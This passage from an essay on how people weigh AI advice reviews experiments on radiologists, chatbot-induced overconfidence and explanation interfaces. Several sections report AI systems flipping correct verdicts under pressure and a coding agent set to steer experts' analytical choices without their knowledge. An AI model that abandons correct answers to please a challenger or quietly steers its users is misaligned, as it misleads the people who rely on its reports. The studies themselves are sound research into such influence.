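For an ideal reader, both multipliers would be 1. The 0.26 applies to the strength of evidence, so it is not a weight of advice, which applies to the distance between two estimates.

#### Giving the AI too little weight

The radiologists' first mistake is to give the AI's evidence too little weight, which appears in the equation as a low multiplier. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 0.25. The AI then makes a prediction that is nine times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without it. If this is entirely new evidence, her odds should rise to 2.25, a probability of 69%. According to the equation, her estimate would rise only to about 35%.

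Agarwal and his co-authors show that this mistake alone could not have made the AI harmful. A reader who adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough, benefits less than she could. When she changes a decision, though, she changes it to the one an ideal reader would make.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they already knew, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose the radiologist's 20% already takes account of a faint shadow, and the AI's prediction is based only on that shadow. She should stay at 20% because the prediction adds no new information, but the equation still puts her at 35%. She therefore adjusts too much when the AI has detected only what she saw, although she still adjusts too little when it has detected something she missed.

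A doctor can even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction after seeing an AI's. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and after seeing a dark patch she puts the chance that her patient has it at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. She might become more confident because 30% is three times the usual rate. But if the AI based its lower estimate on the same patch, she should probably become less confident.

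The researchers sorted the readings by what would happen if radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent:

| Effect of treating the evidence as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −11.1 percentage points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | +3.3 percentage points |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 percentage points |

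The changes, weighted by share, add up to very close to zero because large gains on a quarter of the readings roughly cancelled smaller losses on the rest.

The evidence for these two mistakes is weaker than the evidence that accuracy did not improve, because the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. The five specialists could also have been wrong, and they had seen the clinical history, which made it harder for the AI to match them. But the main results held up when the researchers defined the right answer in several other ways.

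Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Working separately prevents double counting, but radiologists then can't catch the AI's mistakes in the cases it handles alone. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own reading properly, it would be worth giving many more cases to both.

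### Whether experts should listen less

Experts tend to give advice less weight than non-experts do. Logg and her colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public recruited online. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. Among participants who received algorithmic advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the public. The more experienced pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment also relied less on AI.

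An expert can be right to give advice less weight. If the housing officer became as accurate as her program, the best weight for its advice would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The comparison between professionals and the public also depended on only three forecasts, too few to show that the professionals were wrong to trust themselves. The advice was poor on one of the three. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December.

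The radiology experiment is better evidence of underweighting by experts, because it covered thousands of readings and estimated what each radiologist should have concluded.

### How someone can trust a machine too much and too little

Experiments on weight of advice often find that people give a machine's advice too little weight. Experiments on automation bias find people abandoning correct answers because a machine contradicted them, and the same person can make both mistakes.

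Suppose the housing officer gives her program the ideal weight of 0.8, the fixed weight that makes her estimates most accurate over all her repairs. For one repair, she correctly expects 50 days and the program wrongly predicts 70. She revises her estimate to 66, which is 16 days out. An experimenter who looked only at cases where she was right and the program was wrong would say that she relied on it too much. Even a weight of 0.5, which is too low on average, would leave her estimate for this repair ten days out.

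To do better, she needs to know which predictions are likely to be wrong. For example, if she knows that the program's records contain hardly any listed buildings, she can give its predictions less weight for repairs to those buildings and keep the weight at 0.8 for ordinary flats.

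## Fluent AI answers and the willingness to withhold judgment

A chatbot's answer is harder to discount than a number. Suppose a caseworker asks a chatbot whether a claimant who spent five weeks abroad caring for her father can still receive her benefit. The chatbot writes two clear paragraphs, mentioning a rule and an exception, and recommends payment.

The chatbot gives the caseworker reasons he can repeat to his manager, which a risk score would not, but it can make up a reason as easily as an answer. Its explanation would also read much the same if the chatbot had no good basis for it, whereas a fraud score of 0.51 shows that the case was close. If the caseworker disagrees, he can argue with the chatbot and see whether it changes its answer.

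He could also decide that he doesn't know and ask a specialist. Experiments on weight of advice leave this option out, because every participant has to give an estimate.

### Saying "I don't know"

Suspending judgment means withholding an answer because one doesn't know enough to give it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and everyone could decline to answer. Some people also had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which were almost always wrong.

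The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminders of the money at every question | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
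| 4: AI answers appeared automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI answered more questions but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The model must therefore have replaced answers that they would have got right on their own, not just filled gaps in their knowledge. Yet in the second experiment, the average confidence of people with AI was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

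When money was at stake, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Based on the averages from the second experiment, someone without AI would lose about 8 cents over the six questions and someone with AI would lose about 38 cents, while declining every question would lose nothing.

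In the second experiment, money reduced the number of questions on which people asked for the AI's answer from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, and raised the share they got right with AI from 10% to 17%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, rather than their ability to.

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered that they expected money to make people decline more often and access to AI to weaken this effect. None of the three experiments with money showed a significant weakening. In the third, money raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 points with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a moderate weakening.

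The biggest limitation is the choice of questions. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model would get them wrong and nobody could defend following it as a good way to find the answers. But the participants didn't know this, and someone who had often received good answers from chatbots could reasonably have expected more. If a model were right 95% of the time, answering more often would usually be an improvement, and these experiments can't show whether people would still withhold judgment on the other 5%. More capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often got the film questions right, though they all got the hardest one wrong.

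People's willingness to say "I don't know" also seems to depend on small details of how someone asks. Without AI or money, participants declined only 17% of questions in the second experiment, about half the rate in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It distinguishes this from *cognitive offloading*, in which people give part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep thinking about the problem.

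The three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

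In the first experiment, people solved the following shares of the puzzles:

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% includes people who would have reached the same wrong answers on their own, so the fall in the share of puzzles solved, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the chatbot on about 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it had no effect when they ignored it, this suggests a fall of about 27 points on the puzzles where they used it.

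On balance, the chatbot actually helped. It was right about half the time, so people who had access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall. If they behaved the same way with a worse chatbot, it would have to be right only about 36% of the time for them to do as well as people without one:

0.36 × 71.0% + 0.64 × 31.5% ≈ 46%

But they were overconfident. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

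#### Who resisted

Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected the answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short reasoning test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to.

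In the third experiment, some participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious of all answers. Because the same people received both money and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

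#### Whether they really surrendered

Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the answers people gave. They count anyone who consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, even if that person read the explanation carefully and made the same mistake. They don't count someone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation. The experiments show clearly that the chatbot's answers changed what people wrote, but they give weaker evidence that people stopped thinking. Varying the quality of the explanations would help test this, since people who were checking them should reject bad ones more often than good ones.

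The film experiments partly check these findings, because they used another model and a very different kind of question. In those experiments too, people with access to wrong AI answers became less accurate and more confident.

### What people report about their work

Evidence from everyday work relies more on self-reports. In a survey that Lee and colleagues published in 2025, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

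This could mean that trust in AI makes people careless, or that people trust AI most with easy tasks, which need less thought. People may also be poor judges of how critically they have been thinking, as the confidence of Shaw and Nave's participants suggests.

Other experiments find gaps between how people feel about AI and how it affects their work. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, people who used AI to develop business strategies became more confident in those strategies. A general AI assistant modestly improved the strategies' quality, as rated by experts. A more elaborate system with several assistants didn't improve average quality, though it helped experienced managers.

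Among 240 people who received investment advice from an AI in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), the less experienced moved further towards the AI's view than the more experienced did. Yet the more experienced rated the AI higher on moral trust. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

### Why arguing with a chatbot is a poor test

The caseworker might doubt the answer about the claimant's trip abroad and say he thought the limit was four weeks. If the chatbot apologises and changes its answer, he may believe he has caught a mistake. But it might have apologised just as readily if its first answer had been right.

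*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) measured something similar. The researchers used AI models to judge whether other AI systems had completed their tasks. They then added a cue to the models' instructions that pointed to the opposite verdict. Adding up the results for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 on five sets of tasks gives these totals:

| First verdict | Kept | Reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
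| Right | 460 | 287 | 747 |
| Wrong | 82 | 150 | 232 |

Under pressure, the model reversed 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its right ones, so a reversal was some evidence that the original verdict was wrong. But most of the original verdicts were right, so about two-thirds of the reversals (287 of 437) replaced a right verdict with a wrong one.

Of the 542 verdicts that the model kept, 85% were right, compared with 76% of all first verdicts. But the cue appeared in the model's instructions rather than in a user's reply, so an objection from the caseworker might have a larger or smaller effect.

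Newer models differ widely in how often they change an answer when challenged. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this with estimates made in an audit. On a low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra didn't change its estimate in any of 72 trials. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its estimate in 11% of trials and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 in 72%. In the explanations given with the revised estimates, the challenger's standing was a reason to work out the estimate again. That can be sensible, since an experienced auditor who objects may well have noticed a problem.

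If a model keeps its right and wrong answers equally often, a caseworker can't learn whether an answer is right by challenging it. This applies both to a model that never changes its answer and to one that always does. He would do better to look up the rule on absences abroad.

### Analysts who followed a coin flip

The puzzles and film questions had right answers, so following a wrong one was a mistake. Professionals often choose between several reasonable options, which makes it less obvious what counts as relying on AI too much. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a post about a trial, notes that people usually assume experts who give work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves.

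*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme for members.

The work involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, participants could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. Without participants' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option each participant's agent would favour. The agent argued for its option without misrepresenting the data, and had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

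Participants chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Assuming nobody deliberately chose the opposite of what the agent recommended, about 72% of these decisions would have gone the other way if the coin toss had made the agent favour the other option.

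Having an opinion beforehand gave participants limited protection against the agent's influence. Those who had already stated a preference changed their minds in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial.

#### The final recommendation

The agent also favoured one side on the final recommendation, but this had less effect. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of participants recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. That is a difference of only four or five people in a trial of 50.

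The effect is also statistically uncertain. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, the result was significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main one, which adjusted for participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the expected direction, which makes significance easier to reach than with the more common two-tailed test.

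The researchers attribute the smaller effect to participants now having numerical results to compare with a target for the programme. But the agent may already have influenced those results through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent had favoured on the four analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

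#### Limits of the trial

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the trial covered only one task. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to make their influence easier to measure. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the researchers caution that the influence may be weaker in everyday work. Independent trials of other companies' agents in their ordinary settings would show whether it is, and by how much.

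In the trial, three of the 50 participants who used the agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without it. The trial therefore doesn't show that the participants would have been better off without AI. Because those 11 had less experience on average, the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors either.

### Reasons without a source

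When the researchers asked participants to justify their decisions, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. Just over half said that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced the other participants.

The participants weren't necessarily hiding anything. Someone asked why she chose yield per hectare will naturally give a reason without saying where she first heard it, as people do with arguments from textbooks and colleagues. The participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately.

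Experts overlooked outside influences on their judgment long before chatbots. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price affected both groups' valuations equally, but the students admitted this while the estate agents largely denied it. The agents said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

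Arguments taken from a chatbot without acknowledgement are a problem for anyone reviewing a decision. Organisations often ask staff for written reasons as evidence that they have thought about a case. A supervisor who reads a good argument from a caseworker will probably assume that the caseworker came up with it. If a chatbot supplied it, the argument may still be sound, but it is poor evidence that the caseworker considered any alternative.

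### Being persuaded and deferring

TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up intellectual independence. This is a good objection to reading the 86% as a failure rate. An analyst who accepts a good case for measuring yield per hectare hasn't made a mistake, unlike someone who accepts that the ball costs 10 cents. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or simply went along with the agent.

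To distinguish deference from persuasion, an experiment could have the agent give some analysts a recommendation without reasons, others a strong argument and others a weak one. If all three groups followed the agent equally often, they would be deferring. If the strong argument had much more effect than the others, they would at least be responding to its quality. The trial also had no group that heard the same arguments from a human colleague, who might have been just as influential.

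Being persuaded can still be a problem if people hear only one side. Each analyst heard the best honest case for one option from an agent that had no duty to argue for the other. A coin flip decided which option the agent argued for, so most analysts would probably have accepted the opposite case if they had heard it instead. In ordinary use, a model's training may lead it to favour the same option every time, so analysts who all use that model could all lean the same way.

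An analyst could guard against this by asking the agent to make the best case for the other option before she chooses. Researchers could repeat the trial with that step added and see how far the 86% falls.

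## Explanations and interfaces meant to help people disagree

Few people will think to ask a system to argue against its own answer, so designers have tried to make disagreement easier by changing what the screen shows. Most often they add an explanation to the output. How much this can help depends on why the output was hard to understand.

### What an explanation can make clear

Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill and the complexity of the model. An explanation reduces secrecy only by as much as the organisation discloses, whether by choice or because the law requires it. It can help more with lack of skill, because it can describe a calculation in ordinary words.

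Complexity is the hardest obstacle to explaining a model. If a model combines thousands of quantities, any explanation short enough to read must leave most of them out, so explanation software often estimates what mattered. LIME, a widely used program, makes many small changes to an input, such as deleting words from a review, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results. This formula only approximates how the model behaves on inputs similar to the original, and it can be wrong.

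### One loan refusal explained three ways

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks a bank for an £8,000 loan. The bank's model estimates a 34% risk that he won't repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 30% unless a loan officer overrides the result.

A *feature attribution* divides the output among the facts that went into it:

| Fact | Effect on estimated risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average applicant | 15 |
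| Irregular income | +12 |
| Two missed payments | +10 |
| Short time at current address | +5 |
| No other debts | −8 |
| **Total** | **34** |

The officer can check each fact. If the missed payments belong to another man with the same name, taking away 10 points leaves 24%, and the electrician should probably get his loan. She would still need to run the model again, because it might treat irregular income differently in someone who has never missed a payment. She can't tell from the table whether irregular income deserves 12 points. The table also has no row for anything the model never received, such as the year-long contract he signed last week.

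An *example-based explanation* shows her past borrowers who were similar to the applicant. Suppose it shows three, two of whom defaulted. She may notice that one of them ran a café and had little in common with an electrician. But she can't tell how the software measured similarity, and three cases are too few to estimate a default rate. There may have been 60 equally similar borrowers, of whom only nine defaulted.

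A *written rationale* might read, "His irregular income and recent missed payments suggest he would struggle with repayments." This is the easiest version to read and to pass on to him, and she can compare it with the bank's lending policy. But she can't check whether the sentence describes the calculation. A language model could write the same sentence if the risk score had depended on his postcode instead.

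All three are better at exposing a wrong fact than a wrong rule. The electrician is also more likely than the officer to know that the missed payments aren't his, so the mistake may go unnoticed if only the officer sees the explanation.

### When explanations made people agree more

An explanation helps people question an AI's outputs if it leads them to reject more of the wrong ones without rejecting more of the right ones. Many early experiments couldn't test this because the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. With a gap that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they accept its answers without thinking.

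Bansal, Wu and colleagues avoided the problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

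On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights chosen by software did not change this significantly (88%).

That flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers in both cases.

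Accuracy still didn't improve significantly when one of the researchers improved the explanations by picking out the highlights by hand and, for less certain answers, also highlighting the best evidence for the opposite view. But 70% of the people who saw these highlights on beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and his co-authors suggest that most people could easily spot these mistakes, and may then have learned to rely on the AI less.

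### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that explanations had failed because using them took too much work. They tested this on 731 people across five studies, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

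On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, they accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the route. Tracing a route is far less work than solving a maze that large, but a small maze is easy to solve without help. An exploratory analysis found that overall accuracy on the large mazes also rose, so people weren't just rejecting everything.

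The study then tested versions of the explanation that were harder or easier to use. With written directions ("left, up, right") instead of the highlighted route, people accepted about as many wrong exits as they did with no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The formula for when a check is worth the effort would predict these results, because the highlighting makes checking easier and the larger bonus means a check can prevent a larger loss.

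This largely explains the earlier result. A highlighted phrase shows that a beer review contains praise, but the next sentence may contradict it, so checking the AI's answer still means reading the review. Following an argument about a logic question can take about as much thought as answering the question. In both tasks, the explanation hardly reduced the effort of checking the AI's answer.

But the effort of checking doesn't fully explain why people accepted *more* wrong answers when they were given explanations. An explanation that doesn't make checking easier should have no effect, as happened with the written directions for the maze. Perhaps a reason makes an answer more believable even to someone who hasn't checked it, and a list of turns doesn't.

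Mazes are also unusually easy to check. A route is correct if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer had a visible fault. A loan refusal can't be checked this way, because even if every row of the electrician's table is true, he might still have repaid the loan.

Designers can nevertheless make some facts easy to check, for instance by putting a link to the credit record beside "two missed payments". The same applies to chatbots that show their sources. A caseworker who asks whether a claimant can spend five weeks abroad could check the answer in seconds if the link opened at the right paragraph of the rules. A link to a 300-page guide would save him little time and might only make the answer look well researched. Even a good link shows him only the rule that the chatbot cited, and he could still miss an exception on another page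 that the chatbot left out.

### Making people think before they follow

Another approach is to change when people see the explanation, not the explanation itself. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick judgment and makes people think. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three interfaces with 199 people recruited online. Participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from photographs of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI missed the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals. With one interface, people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. With another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and with the third, they had to click to see it. Other participants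 saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no AI.

The table gives the results for finding the ingredient, averaged over the three versions.

| | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The rise from 8% to 27% is an effect of 0.66 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider medium to large. Even so, people did much better on those meals when they had no AI. The three versions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay.

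Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that people lost something on the meals where the AI was right. The averages allow a rough estimate:

- Immediate explanation: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% right when the AI was right
- Cognitive forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67% right when the AI was right

Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 points on a quarter of the meals and lowered it by about five on the rest. If these effects held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. The gains and losses would balance if the AI was wrong about a fifth of the time, or less often if accepting a wrong output did more harm than rejecting a right one.

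The five-point loss is uncertain, and later writers interpret the experiment differently. Vasconcelos and her co-authors say that reliance on correct advice also fell. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, say the two kinds of design performed similarly when the AI was right.

#### Who disliked it and who benefited

People rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for immediate explanations. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less on average, but those differences weren't significant. The clearer pattern was that people who liked or trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could end up with the one that led to more mistakes.

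Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, or how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups became much better at finding the ingredient itself (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively), so the unequal benefit appeared mainly on the full task.

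#### The limits of deciding first

The pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment had also made their own estimates first, and some still abandoned correct ones. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke suggest a possible reason in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, though they don't test it. Someone who decides first still sees a finished answer afterwards and has to work backwards from it, because the system's analysis was never part of their own.

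Romeo and Conti describe a different problem, found in experiments where doctors read heart traces and scans. Doctors who decided before seeing the AI's answer tended to cling to their own view when the AI disagreed, and could come to trust it too much when it agreed. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall, but its wrong answers influenced them more. To choose between the two approaches, a hospital would have to know how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

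### Saying how sure the system is

A display of confidence asks less of people than a forced delay, and it can direct their attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues divided each set of 50 reviews in half by how confident the AI was, and the results show what such a display can do:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident half | 24 | 1 |
| Less confident half | 18 | 7 |

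Someone with time to check only 25 reviews should choose the half on which the AI is less confident, because it contains seven of the eight errors. But she shouldn't treat low confidence as a reason to disagree, since reversing the AI's answer on all 25 would correct seven and make 18 correct answers wrong.

The figure also has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The original scores in this experiment weren't calibrated, so the researchers adjusted them before showing them to anyone.

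Confidence displays have had mixed results. In the meal experiment, some people with an immediate explanation also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and this made no significant difference. Bansal and his co-authors showed evidence for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they didn't get much better at telling which of the doubtful answers were wrong, and their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

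### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, which gives people evidence for and against the possibilities they are considering and leaves the conclusion to them. The more usual approach is to recommend an answer and then justify it, and Miller thinks the problem starts with the recommendation.

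One way to produce such evidence is to calculate its weight:

Weight of evidence = log(how common a fact is if the hypothesis is true / how common it is if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose the loan officer is considering the hypothesis that the electrician will default. If 30% of borrowers who defaulted had missed payments beforehand, compared with 10% of those who repaid, the missed payments have a weight of log(3), or about 1.1. If 20% of defaulters had no other debts, compared with 40% of those who repaid, his lack of other debts has a weight of log(0.5), or about −0.7. The officer sees one fact that counts towards default and a somewhat weaker one against it. She can then consider the new contract, which isn't in the software's data.

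*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a display of this kind with a conventional recommendation and with an explanation shown alone. People who saw evidence for and against made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI. They also rejected slightly more right advice than people who saw the recommendation. The method therefore didn't fully meet the standard of helping people reject more wrong outputs without also rejecting more right ones, but the gain was larger than the loss.

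Other versions use pictures or past cases. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that analyses a photograph of a patient's skin and shows the evidence for and against various cancer diagnoses. Romeo and Conti discuss an experiment with 16 orthopaedic doctors in which the software showed similar past cases instead of making a prediction about an X-ray. Some of these cases contradicted the doctor's first impression.

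Evaluative AI doesn't entirely remove the machine's opinion. The loan officer could add 1.1 and −0.7, get 0.4 and treat it as a recommendation to refuse. If the two facts overlap, she would also be counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did. The software still gathers the evidence separately from her own analysis, as Holmberg and colleagues point out, so someone else has decided which facts she sees.

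Evaluative AI also takes more work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study from medicine, acknowledges that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and suggests using evaluative AI when the stakes are fairly high and the decision maker has time. Miller also accepts that recommendations may be best when an organisation makes decisions at scale. A bank might reasonably use recommendations for most applications and keep evaluative AI for cases near the threshold, like the electrician's.

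### Newer evidence and language models

The main experiments on these methods are several years old, and later work makes the case for explanations look weaker. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make people more accepting of a system without making their decisions more accurate. They are more hopeful about getting people to check the system's output.

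Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output, helped radiologists reading mammograms only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the radiologists tended to diagnose disease that wasn't there, apparently because they concentrated on the coloured areas. In a study of chemotherapy prescriptions, none of four kinds of explanation significantly improved people's ability to notice wrong recommendations. People choosing job candidates made better decisions when they examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them check more, while stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

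That last study suggests an easy remedy, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign how thoroughly people checked. People who check carefully may also be better at choosing candidates.

Although the review is recent, only five of its 35 studies appeared in 2025. Romeo and Conti left out preprints and conference papers, where much of the research on explanations appears. They also summarise the studies one by one instead of combining their results, so the review doesn't estimate the average effect of an explanation.

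People who use a language model can ask it questions about its explanation, which participants in the older experiments couldn't do. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 recent works, describes a 2025 experiment by He and colleagues in which people made loan decisions with the help of explanations they could discuss. The conversation increased their trust and confidence, especially when the explanations sounded fluent and human. But they relied more on wrong advice and understood less about which facts had affected the output.

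This means the loan officer could feel better informed after a conversation about the electrician's refusal, but be less likely to find the mistake. The experiment doesn't show that every language model would have this effect. A model that showed her the credit record might work better than one that just continued the conversation.

Other recent results are mixed. In a 2025 study of meal planning for people with diabetes, displays of the AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but written explanations didn't stop them from following wrong advice. Questions and feedback meant to make people reflect often reduced both performance and trust. The gains from cognitive forcing in the older meal experiment may therefore not carry over to other designs, even for a similar task.

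Explanations have worked better when they were closely tied to something people could see. Coloured overlays improved people's precision in checking whether medical images were correctly lined up, without adding to their workload. As in the mazes, the overlay showed people where they could look for the fault.

Explanations may also work better when people discuss them with each other. Samu and colleagues describe another 2025 experiment, in which people classified mushrooms. Explanations helped groups avoid wrong AI advice and improved their final accuracy, but individuals benefited less. The groups took longer to decide, and the explanations didn't make them less likely to reject correct advice.

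## What it costs an employee to override the system

An employer's paperwork, targets and treatment of staff who turn out to be mistaken all affect whether employees override an output they think is wrong, and they usually make it easier to follow the system. In Poland's job centres, for example, counsellors had to type a justification if they changed the computer's classification of an unemployed person, but not if they accepted it.

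### How sure an employee needs to be

Suppose a caseworker in the imaginary benefits office cares only about his own time and trouble. For him, overriding an output is cheaper than following it when

*p* > (*w* + *O*) / (*O* + *F*)

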